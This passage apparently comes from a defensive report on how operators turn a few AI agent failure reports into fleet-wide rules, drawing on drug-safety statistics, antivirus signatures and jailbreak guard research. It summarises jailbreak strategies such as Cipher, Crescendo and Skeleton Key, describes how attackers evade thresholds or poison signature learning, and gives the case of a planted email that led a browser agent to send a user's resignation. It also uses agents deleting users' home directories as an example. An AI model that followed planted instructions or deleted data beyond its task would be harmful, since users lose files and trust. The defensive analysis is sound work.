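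If μ is the number of cases expected by chance so far and *c* is the number seen, the score is *c* × ln(*c*/μ) − *c* + μ when *c* is greater than μ, and zero otherwise. The researchers raise an alarm if the score reaches a preset bound. If μ reaches a preset limit first, they stop without raising one. A bound of 3.5 gives about a 5% chance of a false alarm over a period in which about a dozen cases are expected by chance.

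In the earlier example, an isolated fault produced 0.005 reports a day. With a bound of 3.5, the rule becomes:

| Reports so far | Raise the alarm if μ is still below | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 27 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 78 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 148 |

If the fault is 100 times as frequent, the alarm comes after 2.7 days on average. The maximised test's advantage over Wald's rule is greater for a milder fault. If the fault is only ten times as frequent as an isolated one, nobody would report it in the first 4.6 days in 79% of cases, and Wald's rule would then dismiss it. The maximised test would raise the alarm within 78 days in at least 75% of cases.

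The test needs a reliable μ, so it suits vaccines better than most drugs. The researchers use health insurers' records, which show how many people received each vaccine and when. An operator's task logs similarly show how many tasks its agents ran and when.

### When one case is enough

Doctors usually treat a single case report as weak evidence. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, argue that some need no confirmation, and describe four kinds:

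- The injury contains the drug. Some patients have had kidney stones made almost entirely of triamterene, a diuretic.
- The injury is in a place or pattern that only the drug could explain, such as tissue damage where a chemotherapy drug leaked from a vein.
- A test on the patient reproduces the reaction. Doctors can apply a drug to the skin and shine ultraviolet light on it, with untreated and unlit patches for comparison.
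- The patient has an infection, and the organism matches one in the product.

Aronson and Hauben compare the first kind to catching a culprit at the scene of the crime, but they warn that a suspect found there may be a bystander. For example, a kidney stone that contains only a little triamterene may have formed for other reasons. Even when a case is conclusive, they say, researchers need further studies to measure the risk.

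Agents often leave evidence of the first kind. If the log contains the command that deleted a user's home directory, and the files disappeared at that moment, one report is enough to establish that the agent did it. The operator still has to rule out coincidence, such as an agent removing some temporary files just as a faulty backup program wiped the user's other files. The log also doesn't show how many other users are at risk.

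Most drug reactions are less clear, so assessors use checklists. The best known is the Naranjo scale of 1981, which has ten questions, including whether the reaction began after the patient took the drug, whether it faded when the patient stopped, whether anything else could have caused it, and whether it came back when the patient took the drug again (called rechallenge). Rechallenge adds two points if the reaction returns and subtracts one if it doesn't. Assessors call the drug a definite cause if the total is nine or more, a probable cause if it is five to eight, and a possible cause if it is one to four.

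Rechallenge is persuasive, and according to Aronson and Hauben it is more persuasive when the patient doesn't know whether the dose is the drug or a placebo. But doctors can rarely justify giving a patient something again when it may have nearly killed them. Replay is the equivalent for agents and is better in almost every respect. An operator can repeat it many times without hurting anyone, and a control like those Wang and colleagues used serves as the placebo.

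### From a signal to a decision

Regulators distinguish three concepts. A signal of disproportionate reporting is only a number above a threshold. A signal is information suggesting a new and possibly causal link that is likely enough to deserve checking. A risk is the probability and severity of harm to patients. Cutroneo and colleagues complain that many published analyses treat a signal of disproportionate reporting as if it were a risk.

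Assessors first check whether the drug's label already lists the reaction. They then read the individual reports to see whether the cases resemble each other and whether the details suggest a cause. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* describes the statistics as a way to focus attention on groups of reports when there are too many to read.

Most potential signals don't survive this process. In 2025 the European Medicines Agency reviewed 1,201 of them in detail. It closed 894 (74%), kept 99 under observation and was still working on 175 at the end of the year. Only 33 (2.7%) went to its safety committee. National regulators sent another 27, and these were the outcomes for all 60:

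| Outcome by the end of 2025 | Signals |
|---|---|
| Update to the product information | 26 |
| Assessment still under way | 21 |
| Routine monitoring only | 12 |
| Formal review of the product | 1 |

Even a confirmed signal therefore tends to lead only to an added line of text. One of the 26 updates added eyelash growth to the known effects of afatinib, a cancer drug. Suspensions are much rarer, and a later section covers the best-known ones.

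*Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) followed 603 potential signals that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published between 2008 and 2019. Of the 413 that the FDA had resolved, 322 (78%) led to regulatory action, nearly always a label change. This percentage is very different from the European one, but the two describe different stages of a similar process. The FDA publishes a signal only after some initial checking, while the European 1,201 includes combinations that assessors rejected immediately.

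Neither figure shows how many signals were true. Relevant published research existed for 57 of the resolved FDA signals, and at least one study supported the FDA's action in only 17 of those cases (30%). The FDA may have had unpublished evidence, or it may have acted on too little evidence. Loke and colleagues looked at signals that researchers outside the regulators had published. They found 56 supposedly new reactions to 24 drugs, and no later study had confirmed any of them. In their earlier work on 63 published case reports, 52 had received no detailed evaluation after almost six years, and controlled studies had supported three. Most of these signals were never tested, so they may be true or false.

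An operator can do better by recording what became of every flag, which supplies the probability *P* that the *C*/*L* rule requires. Of the European signals on which assessors reached a view in 2025, about 3% went to the committee, and about 69% of the committee's finished cases led to some action. If an operator's flags had the same record, and action was a fair sign of a systematic fault, a raw flag would have a *P* of about 0.02. That justifies only a change costing less than a fiftieth of the harm it might prevent, which might include an extra monitoring rule. A flag that had passed review would have a *P* of about 0.7 and could justify blocking a tool. Three reports produce only a raw flag, so it would be a mistake to block a tool at that threshold.

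### Public-health methods applied to AI incidents

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Abraham, Chen and colleagues tested whether statistics of this general kind work on public reports about AI. They borrowed from epidemiology the idea that a hazard passes through phases. Their phases are no known occurrence, rare, rapidly expanding, endemic, and two in which controls are working. They infer the phase from incident counts in the AI Incident Database and correct for late reports, exposure and media attention where the data allow.

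Driverless cars offered a rare chance to check the results. California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and to disclose their mileage each year. Abraham and colleagues assigned a phase to each of 85 months twice, once from the incident database and once from the official collision reports. The two assignments agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062. The monthly counts were barely correlated (0.12), and shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late news stories did little to improve the match.

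Part of this failure was inevitable, because the incident database had no driverless-car incidents in 46 of the 85 months, while California had at least one collision every month. In the other 39 months the two agreed 13 times, which is still poor given that about eight matches were expected by chance. California's figures are also an imperfect benchmark, since they include minor bumps that no journalist would cover, and mileage data were available for only four of the years. But a public database that has no incidents for more than half the months can't show whether a hazard is growing.

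Raw incident counts stayed flat between late 2020 and late 2024, but incidents per million miles appeared to fall because the cars drove more miles. The decline was small enough to be due to chance.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should decide the phase, with the statistics as an aid. As a demonstration, they read the incident reports without the official data and picked out three turning points: the first incident involving Waymo in 2016, the expansion of its rival Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's exit after an incident in October 2023. They say this recovered two of the most important boundaries in the California record. The demonstration is weak evidence for relying on experts, because anyone who follows the industry already knows when Cruise stopped driving. Their negative result is more convincing, and it applies to anyone who hopes to set a threshold for agents from press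 reports.

### Versions and adversaries

An operator has the exposure data and the replays that drug regulators lack. But a drug stays the same for decades, and Cutroneo and colleagues count a drug as new for its first five years. The European Medicines Agency screens its reports monthly for some substances and every three or six months for others. An operator that worked at this pace might retire a version of its agent before screening the reports about it a second time.

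Frequent updates also split the counts. If four deletions are spread over four versions, no version reaches the minimum of three. Pooling the versions solves that but can hide a fault that only the latest one has. Shrinkage is a compromise that uses the old version's record as the prior for the new one. Suppose the old version had two failures in ten million tasks, and the operator gives that record a tenth of its weight (*a* = 0.2, *b* = 1,000,000). If the new version then has three failures in its first million tasks, the estimated rate is 3.2 in two million, or 1.6 per million. That is eight times the old rate, but about half the new version's raw rate of three per million.

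Adversaries are a harder problem, and drug safety doesn't prepare an operator for them, because attackers, unlike side effects, can adapt to warnings. An attacker can reword a prompt injection so that the resulting reports fall into different categories, none of which reaches three. An attacker could also file 400 false complaints about other tools and push a real signal below the threshold, as the news story did. Minimum counts exist to filter out coincidence, so once an operator has reproduced an attack in a replay, waiting for two more reports mostly gives the attacker time to find more victims.

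## How do antivirus makers turn a few samples into a rule for every machine?

Antivirus makers have dealt with adaptive attackers for decades, and they act on fewer cases than drug regulators do. An analyst may have only one or two samples of a new malicious program when the company sends every customer a signature, a rule for recognising it. A signature that is too narrow misses the next variant, while one that is too broad blocks harmless software on every machine that receives it. An operator that wants to block a pattern of agent behaviour after a few failures faces the same trade-off.

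### From exact copies to behaviour

| Type of rule | What it matches | Samples needed | Changes it survives | What it wrongly catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | A fingerprint computed from every byte of a file | 1 | None | Almost nothing, unless an analyst mislabels a clean file |
| Byte pattern | One string of bytes | 1 if an analyst picks the string | Changes elsewhere in the file | Harmless files that contain the string |
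| Family signature | Several strings that related samples share | About 3 | Changes to everything except the shared strings | Harmless files built from the same components |
| YARA rule | Any combination of strings and conditions, written in the YARA language | 1 or more | Depends on how loosely the analyst writes it | Depends on the same thing |
| Behavioural rule | What a program does when it runs | 1 or more | A complete rewrite, if the program still acts the same way | Harmless programs that do similar things, such as backup tools |

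Blocking one exact command from an agent is like blocking a file by its hash. It would be nearly useless, because the next copy of the agent will probably word the command differently. OpenAI's check on the target of each deletion in Codex is a behavioural rule.

### Making a signature from three samples

*Polygraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2005) automatically generates signatures for worms, which spread by attacking flaws in network software. A polymorphic worm scrambles its code each time it spreads, so its copies look different. But a message that exploits a particular flaw usually has to contain certain fixed fragments to work. The researchers surveyed more than fifteen known flaws and found that nearly all required such fragments.

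Their system works in four steps:

1. Collect a set of suspicious messages and a set of ordinary ones.
2. Find every string of at least two bytes that appears in at least three of the suspicious messages.
3. Group the suspicious messages. Each one starts as its own group. The system merges the two groups whose joint signature matches the fewest ordinary messages, and repeats this until any further merge would match too many.
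4. Discard groups with fewer than three messages, and output a signature for each of the others.

The researchers then tested the signatures on ordinary traffic that the system had not seen. They used 125,301 ordinary requests to test the signatures for an attack on the Apache web server. All four kinds of signature below caught every new copy of the worm, but some raised far more false alarms than others.

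| Signature | Ordinary requests wrongly matched |
|---|---|
| Longest shared string | 92.5% |
| Most distinctive single string | 0.008% (about 10 requests) |
| All the shared strings, in any order | 0.0024% (about 3) |
| All the shared strings, in a fixed order | 0.0008% (about 1) |

The longest shared string was the web protocol's version label, which nearly every harmless request also contains. A feature shared by all the failures is therefore a poor basis for a rule until the operator has checked how common it is in successful tasks.

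Three samples were always enough to produce the right signature. Two never were, because each copy of the Apache worm had about 900 bytes of random filler, and any two copies share about 12 two-byte strings by chance. A signature that requires all 12 will almost never match another copy. Three copies share only about 0.2 such strings on average.

Agent failures may need more than three samples, because their irrelevant features are much more common than a random pair of bytes. Suppose half of all tasks run on a Mac, half involve Python, and so on for ten unrelated features. On average, three failures will have 1.25 of these features in common, and a rule that requires one of them will miss half of later failures. With ten failures, the average falls to 0.01.

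The system also worked on badly sorted samples. When the researchers mixed five copies of a worm with up to 50 ordinary messages, the grouping step still put the five copies together. But with that many ordinary messages mixed in, the system also produced signatures for groups of similar ones. An operator that feeds unchecked complaints into such a system could block whatever its customers most often complain about.

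### Samples made to mislead

A year later, Newsome, Karp and Song showed in *Paragraph* that their own system could fail if an attacker chose what it learned from. If the early copies of a worm all contain the same irrelevant features, the system treats those features as essential. Later copies can leave them out, and the signature no longer matches. In a model with a million vulnerable machines, the system stopped an ordinary polymorphic worm after it had infected 0.5% of them. A worm that used this trick infected 33%, even though the model assumed that each new signature reached every machine instantly.

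A more flexible kind of signature gives each string a score and matches any message with a high enough total. It resists this trick because no single string is essential. But an attacker can defeat it by making the attack resemble an uncommon kind of legitimate message. The defender must then either block those legitimate messages or miss the attack. An attacker who can't harm a fleet's users directly might instead try to make the operator block the users' work.

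Newsome and colleagues suggest two remedies: learning from samples the attacker did not make, and working out what each feature does before putting it in a rule. Brumley, Newsome and colleagues took the second approach in *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures* (2006). They derived signatures from the flaw in the software instead of from the attacks, so that one signature matches every way of exploiting the flaw.

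Agent operators can use both remedies because they can replay a failure. They can remove one feature at a time, as Anthropic did when it edited its transcripts, to find which ones affect whether the agent fails, and keep only those in the rule. Replaying one failure this way can provide more useful samples than several user reports.

Any method can learn only so much from an attacker's samples. Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008), in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, proved how many mistakes an attacker can force. Suppose the correct signature has *n* features, and the attacker can hide each one among decoys, leaving the method with *r* equally plausible candidates for it. There are then *r*^*n* possible signatures, or 65,536 with four features and 16 candidates for each.

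| What the defender will tolerate | Mistakes the attacker can force | With *n* = 4 and *r* = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Both missed attacks and false alarms | At least *n* × log₂ *r* | 16 |
| No false alarms | At least *n* × (*r* − 1) missed attacks | 60 |
| No missed attacks | At least *r*^*n* − 1 false alarms | 65,535 |

A defender who accepts both false alarms and missed attacks can rule out about half of the remaining signatures with each mistake, so about 16 mistakes narrow 65,536 signatures to one. Choosing at random can at best halve that number of mistakes. A defender who accepts no false alarms has to start by requiring all 64 candidates, and each missed attack may show only that one of them was unnecessary. If the defender instead accepts no missed attacks, it has to block every combination that might be the right one, and each false alarm may rule out only one.

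The proof assumes that the defender eventually learns the true label of every sample, so real defenders may do worse. It also assumes that the correct signature never changes, which is why the mistakes eventually stop. If an attacker finds a second flaw, the count of mistakes starts again.

Venkataraman and colleagues also show that learning is easier when fewer of an attack's features occur together in normal traffic. If only two of the four features ever do, the minimum number of mistakes for a common class of learning methods falls from 16 to four. Patterns work best against attacks that have little in common with legitimate activity.

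### Rules written by language models

Language models now do much of the work that analysts used to do by hand. *Trident*, a 2026 study, had Google's Gemini 3 Pro read reports of what malicious programs did when they ran. The model picked out the behaviours that distinguished each program from harmless software and wrote a rule for each behaviour. The study obtained 13,998 rules from one month's 4,307 samples.

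One of the rules wrongly matched 158 of 7,006 samples, a false-positive rate of 2.3%. That is far too high to block programs automatically, but *Trident* treats the number of rules that match a program as a measure of confidence, so a single match need not block it. Antivirus makers can also test a rule on harmless samples and discard it before it does any damage.

The size of such a test limits how low a false-positive rate it can establish. By the rule of three, a rule that matches none of 7,006 harmless samples could still wrongly match about one in 2,300. False positives also add up across rules. If each of 13,998 rules wrongly matched one in a million harmless programs, and no two rules matched the same program, together they would match 1.4% of all harmless programs. An operator that lets a model write a new rule after every failure has to test the whole collection as well as each addition.

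Models can write both narrow and broad rules. *Automatically Generating Rules of Malicious Software Packages via Large Language Model* (2025) describes RuleLLM, which writes rules for detecting malicious open-source packages in two formats, YARA and Semgrep. About 80% of the YARA rules matched fewer than ten packages each, mostly because they relied on one specific string, while ten rules matched more than 100 each. Only 40% of the Semgrep rules, which look for patterns in source code, matched fewer than ten, but the broader rules may produce more false positives. When rules take little effort to write, it is more practical to use many narrow ones, each of which an operator can withdraw separately.

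### A system file mistaken for a virus

At 6 a.m. Pacific time on 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released a routine update called DAT 5958. It contained a signature for W32/Wecorl.a, a virus that attacks Windows system files. On computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, the signature also matched svchost.exe, a file that Windows needs. McAfee's software quarantined or deleted the file, and the computers lost their network connections or restarted over and over.

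*Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines* (Prince, 2010) reports that several emergency rooms in Rhode Island turned away patients without traumatic injuries. McAfee first said that the error had affected less than half of one percent of its business customers, then changed this to a "small percentage", according to *McAfee Retracts Lowball Bug Damage Estimate* (bennyboy64). The company never gave a number of machines, but IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* mentions guesses as high as 300,000.

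On the day of the release, a McAfee spokesman said that the signature had passed the company's quality tests. The next day Barry McPherson, an executive, said in a statement quoted by AFP's *McAfee* (2010) that a recent change to the test environment had let the faulty file through. 404 Tech Support's *Follow-up* (2010), written by a customer who attended a talk by a McAfee engineer, reports that another engineer had changed the test environment to match the computers of a government defence customer, and that nobody had changed it back. That hid the problem on Windows XP Service Pack 3. A signature can pass a test on clean files and still be dangerous if the test leaves out software that many customers use.

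McAfee removed the update from its download servers for corporate users within five hours, according to a statement published by Krebs on Security (2010). That protected only machines that had not yet received it. The engineer said that McAfee had no quick way to recall a file once copies had spread to other servers. The tool that companies used to update all their machines had spread the bad file faster. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* points out that the tool couldn't undo the damage, because the affected machines had lost their network connections. Someone had to repair each computer by hand. One security executive estimated that this took 30 minutes per machine, which would be 150,000 hours of work for 300,000 machines.

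McAfee promised to test each update in three separate places and to keep a list of critical system files that its software must not treat as malicious. An operator could keep a similar list of essential tasks and reject any rule that would stop one of them.

### A rule that crashed 8.5 million machines

CrowdStrike's failure in July 2024 happened because the software that read the new rule crashed, not because the rule mistook something harmless for an attack.

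CrowdStrike's security program, the Falcon sensor, runs on customers' computers and loads part of its code into the kernel, the core of the operating system. Between releases of the sensor, the company sends out behavioural rules as small data files. In February 2024 it added a type of rule for detecting attacks that abuse communication between Windows programs. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition of this type had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied values for only 20.

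The mismatch caused no problems at first because the tests and the first four rules of this type had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a specific value in that field. The program that checks new rules was built on the assumption that the sensor would supply all 21 values, so it let the rule through. When the sensor looked for the 21st value, it read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

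CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists the success of the four earlier rules as one reason the company trusted the new ones. Four successes are very little evidence, since even a fair sample of that size would only rule out failure rates above 53%, with 95% confidence. These four weren't a fair sample, because none of them used the broken part.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. In that time it crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), but many of them ran critical services. Airlines cancelled 3,000 flights and delayed 11,800 more, and the outage disrupted surgeries and emergency call centres, according to PYMNTS's *Trending*. Members of Congress put the losses to businesses at more than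 $5 billion, The Washington Times (2024) reports.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor in stages. Its own staff received each version first, then early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. These protections did not apply to the rules. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress, shares updates* reports that CrowdStrike sent out 10 to 12 updates a day, each to all customers at once. Similarly, an operator may test a new model for weeks but add a line to every agent's instructions in minutes, although both can change what the whole fleet does.

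### Releasing a rule in stages

After the crash, CrowdStrike began releasing rules in what it calls rings. A rule goes first to a small group of machines, and the company waits and measures the effects before sending it to the next, larger group. If crashes, false alarms or slowdowns increase, the company withdraws the rule. Customers can also choose when and where they receive new rules.

The first group has to be large enough to reveal the problem. If a rule breaks one machine in 200, a group of 600 has a 95% chance of containing at least one that breaks. The machines also have to be varied. A company's own computers are convenient to use first but may all have the same set-up. An office without Windows XP, for example, would not have noticed McAfee's error.

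For agents, the number of tasks matters more than the number of copies. To detect a block that wrongly stops one task in 10,000, the operator needs about 30,000 tasks. In a fleet that does ten million tasks a day, 1% of the copies would complete that many in about seven hours, and 10% would take 43 minutes. If the operator relies on complaints and only one wrongly stopped task in 20 leads to one, 1% of the copies would need six days. Logging every task that the block stops and having someone check a sample is much faster.

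An automatic halt also has to detect the failure. A crashed computer can't send a report, so a count of error messages might look normal while machines are failing. The halt should therefore also trigger when machines stop reporting. For agents, the equivalent is a drop in completed tasks.

Staging leaves most customers without the new protection during the first stages. Suppose that without staging, a failure like CrowdStrike's would happen once in ten years, or about once in 40,000 updates at 11 updates a day. If a first stage of 1% of machines prevents 99% of a $5 billion loss, staging saves an average of about $120,000 per update. By this rough estimate, staging is worthwhile unless the delay costs customers more than that per update on average.

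Delaying most rules probably does much less harm. The July rule was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques, so a delay of a few hours would have done almost no harm. IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024) reports that after the change, CrowdStrike still released 10 to 12 updates a day, so staging doesn't seem to have reduced the number of rules.

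Delay matters more when an attack is spreading quickly. A four-hour delay would cost less than $2,000 with the systematic fault in the earlier example, but an attack that doubled every hour would be 16 times as large after four hours. An operator needs a faster rollout with shorter stages for such attacks, but even ten minutes on 1% of the fleet would reveal a rule that stops everything.

Leaving the delay to customers works less well. The McAfee engineer's audience took away the advice to hold back each update so that somebody else would hit any fault first. 404 Tech Support raises the possibility that everybody delays, in which case nobody would find the fault until they all installed the update together. A company avoids this problem by choosing the first group to receive the update itself.

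Another option is to run a new rule on the whole fleet without blocking anything, and count what it would have blocked. This is usually the safest first step, but it still carries risk. CrowdStrike's July rule crashed the machines even though it was only collecting data.

Withdrawing a bad rule quickly is more useful for agents than it was for either company. If the rule runs on the operator's own servers, removing it there unblocks every copy of the agent at once, and nobody has to repair millions of computers by hand. The tasks it interrupted may still be lost, so operators still need to release rules in stages.

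Rules can also be set to expire, as McAfee's emergency signature files were. Customers used these files before the next regular update, and they expired automatically after a fixed period. A reader's comment on Krebs on Security quotes two McAfee help pages that give this period as 14 and 30 days. Expiry suits a block that an operator imposes after one or two reports. If the investigation finds nothing, the block ends without anyone having to remember to remove it, and if the fault is real, the operator has until then to write a narrower rule.

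### Where agents differ from malicious programs

Protecting AI agents resembles protecting computers in two important ways. In both cases, attackers vary a technique that works. All copies also share the same software, so a single rule can protect the whole fleet or, if the rule is bad, stop the whole fleet from working.

The biggest difference is that an agent's harmful and legitimate actions can be identical. A command that deletes a folder is correct if the user asked for it and harmful otherwise, so no signature of the command can distinguish the two cases. Venkataraman and colleagues' limits are strictest here, because nearly all the features of the harmful act also occur together in normal work. A rule is more likely to work when it includes context, such as what the user asked for, or when the action is rarely legitimate. For example, checking for deletions of a home directory works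 fairly well because few people want an agent to do that.

Many attacks on agents also lack the fixed fragments that Polygraph relied on. A worm has to contain particular bytes to trigger a flaw, but an attacker can word a prompt injection in many different ways, so rules that match specific text will miss many variants. This is one reason AI developers use trained classifiers. A rule based on what the attack makes the agent do, such as sending private files to an unknown address, is harder to evade by rewording.

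An operator also has no perfect equivalent of a collection of clean files. It can test a rule on past tasks that drew no complaints, but some of those will be unreported failures. If a rule matches 50 such tasks, all 50 may be real failures, so someone has to read the matches before rejecting the rule. Newsome and colleagues suggest using ordinary traffic that is about a month old, so that attackers can't easily plant misleading examples in it. For agents, tasks that old may come from an earlier version with different tools.

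Antivirus software that finds a match usually has to decide by itself whether to quarantine the file, and a mistake can disable the computer. An AI agent can pause and ask the user to confirm a deletion, so a false match may only delay the user by a few seconds. The operator can therefore use a broader rule, as long as the questions are rare enough that users still read them.

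## How well can an AI defence learn an attack class from one example?

AI developers use trained classifiers, often called guards, against prompt injection. These smaller AI models check what enters or leaves an agent and block whatever looks like an attack. When a new attack appears, the operator may have only one example from which to teach the guard a whole attack class, and one example doesn't show where the class ends.

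Most experiments on this problem use jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give help its developer has trained it to refuse. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) noted that attackers had broken some of the best defences within hours of release. They proposed watching for new jailbreaks and blocking each one's whole class after seeing a few examples, instead of trying to build a guard that resists every jailbreak.

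### One example and a thousand imitations

The tests covered six jailbreak strategies. PAIR uses a second model to keep rewording a request, ReNeLLM hides the request inside another task, and Cipher encodes it. Crescendo builds up to the request over a conversation, many-shot jailbreaking relies on a long run of examples, and Skeleton Key uses a prompt meant to persuade the model to adopt new rules.

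The researchers gave each defence one or more successful jailbreaks per strategy, then tested it on new ones. Some tests used the same strategy for different harmful requests. Others used an altered version of the strategy that the defence had not seen, such as a different code for Cipher. The targets were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, all guarded by Llama Guard 2.

All five defences started by having a language model imitate the examples. It made 1,000 attempts per strategy, applying the same technique to other harmful requests. The defences then used the imitations in different ways:

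| Defence | How it uses the examples and imitations | How it did on altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained guard | Trains the guard on them, along with harmless prompts | Best of the five |
| Text patterns | A model writes patterns that match them, and any match blocks a prompt | Much worse than on the original strategy |
| Similarity classifier | Turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and learns which lists belong to attacks | Much worse than on the original strategy |
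| Examples for the guard | Shows the guard the five most similar known attacks before it judges a prompt | Only somewhat worse |
| Added reminder | Adds a sentence to the user's prompt that reminds the model of its principles | Sometimes better |

With one example per strategy, the retrained guard cut the success rate of jailbreaks more than 240-fold when they used the same strategy as an example, and more than 15-fold when they used an altered version. A jailbreak that used to work half the time would work about 0.2% of the time, or about 3.2% if altered. But attackers can try again. If each altered attempt had an independent 3.2% chance, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding within 22 attempts. The guard therefore gives the operator more time, and about 21 more chances to notice the attacker, but it doesn't block the whole class of attack.

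The text patterns were nearly as quick to learn. With one example per strategy, they cut attack success more than 15-fold on the original strategies. They did worse on altered versions, probably because they match particular characters, as byte patterns for malware do, and the alterations changed those characters.

### Why quantity mattered more than a better imitator

Without any imitations, 12% of the test jailbreaks got past the retrained guard. With 1,000 imitation attempts per strategy, about 1.3% did. The researchers repeated the original examples to make both training sets the same size, so the improvement came from variety rather than more training. A single example combines the technique with a topic and some accidental wording, and the guard can't learn from it which of these matters. The imitations keep the technique and change the rest. Polygraph needed three samples of a worm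 for the same purpose, but here a language model generates the additional samples.

Using a stronger model to write the imitations helped much less than adding imitations in the first place. Adding them cut the retrained guard's failures by almost 90%, while going from the weakest model (8 billion parameters) to the strongest (405 billion) cut failures by about 40%. The improvement wasn't steady, and the other four defences hardly benefited. One plausible reason is that copying a technique from an example is fairly easy, so even a weak model does it well enough. Peng and colleagues also suggest that some models are harder to prompt into writing jailbreaks.

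The imitations are guesses about the class, and many were poor. In one, the generator replaced a dangerous request with a request for a device to warn neighbours of an emergency. A guard that trains on enough examples like this will learn to block harmless requests, so an operator should read a sample of the imitations. The generator can also miss variations of the attack, so the operator should add any real attacks it can find.

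### Harmless requests near the edge

All five defences made the system refuse more harmless prompts. Peng and colleagues measured this on WildChat, a collection of real prompts to ChatGPT, and considered the increases acceptable. The retrained guard's increase was very small, but the test was easy. The researchers had adjusted the guard to keep its previous refusal rate and had trained it on harmless prompts from the same collection. WildChat's prompts had also been filtered for inappropriate content, so few would have looked much like an attack.

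Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes how the company adopted rapid response for the guards that stop its models from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from outside testers who had tried to get past an earlier guard, and split them by date into two halves. Training on imitations of the earlier half cut the success rate in the later half from 11% to 0.53%. But the guard also blocked 21.5% of harmless advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic expected training on more such questions to correct this.

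Splitting the prompts by date makes the test more realistic, because the guard has to handle attacks that came later, as it would in use. The test still leaves out an important difficulty, because the later testers were not facing the retrained guard and so had no reason to look for ways around it.

Anthropic trained a new guard in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluated it in another hour or two, but releasing it could take days. An operator's slow steps are therefore likely to be noticing the attack and releasing the fix safely.

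### What developers do with one report, or none

In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a way past the cybersecurity safeguards of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new guard that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more routine coding and debugging. One report was enough to prompt a change that affected every user. The 99% figure applies to the reported technique, so it doesn't show how well the guard would handle an altered version.

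Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how much they let an attacker do. A minor one unlocks only requests that the guard was blocking as a precaution, a narrow one unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole range of them. This breadth is one of four factors in Anthropic's draft severity scale, where a technique that works on only a single software vulnerability scores zero for breadth. Breadth helps determine *L*, the harm a fix could prevent. But even a narrow attack class can be worded in endless ways, and the range of wordings determines how hard the class is to learn.

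OpenAI has made a fleet-wide change without waiting for a failure in real use. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an AI attacker that the company trained to find prompt injections against Atlas, its browser agent. In one demonstration, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of the out-of-office reply the user had requested. After the attacker found a new class of injections, OpenAI retrained the agent's model against them and released the new version to all Atlas users.

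This approach has an advantage over imitating one example because the attacker tests each injection on a simulated copy of the agent, so OpenAI can collect many confirmed attacks. But OpenAI published no failure rates from before and after the update, and it said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### Rules that agents learn from their own failures

Attacks can reach agents through files and web pages as well as prompts, and can look like ordinary business information. *CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes a new rule when an attack gets through. The system tests each candidate rule on known attacks and on harmless text, and rejects rules that miss too many attacks or block too much harmless text.

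The researchers collected 200 prompt injections from nine families and planted them in files, search results and web pages. Before the system learned anything from them, between 77% and 80% succeeded against three agents. After it added four rules, just under 40% succeeded. The system had learned from failures in the same collection, though, so this result is weak evidence of how well it would stop new attacks.

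A separate experiment set aside 100 of the injections for testing. The system detected 16% of these at the start and 30% after it had worked through the nine families one at a time. It wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless texts both before and after. Some of the new rules, such as one for false ledger updates and one for follow-up emails, caught every test case in their family. The low overall figure therefore combines results from families the system learned very well and families it hardly learned at all.

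When the researchers gave the system the failures from all nine families at once, it couldn't write an acceptable rule. The failures had too little in common, so no rule could cover enough of them without blocking harmless text. An operator with ten assorted failures should therefore sort them by likely cause before writing a rule, even if this leaves only one or two in each group.

The choice of harmless examples made a large difference here too. The system blocked no harmless tasks in one standard test with ordinary tasks, but it blocked 13% to 19% of harmless conversations in another test, where they had the same structure as the attacks. Every percentage in the second test is a multiple of one in 31, so it probably had only 31 harmless conversations, of which the system blocked four to six. The exact rate is very uncertain but clearly above zero.

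### Learning a new class without forgetting the old ones

Each update can also weaken what a guard learned earlier. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found that existing guards stopped as few as 12% of jailbreaks of an unfamiliar kind. Its own guard, which looks for unfamiliar prompts and learns from them, stopped all of them after a median of two updates. It then scored 85% on the original material, using a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. Llama Guard scored 80% after the same kind of training.

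*COPA* (2026) mixes old attacks into each update to prevent forgetting, giving priority to those the model still handles badly. Chen, Wei and colleagues found in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* that very few examples can make a model much more resistant to a particular jailbreak. Their system looks up relevant examples when a prompt arrives. Adding new examples doesn't overwrite old ones, so this approach should reduce the risk of forgetting. With any method, operators should repeat their tests for old attack classes after every update.

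### Attackers who respond to the defence

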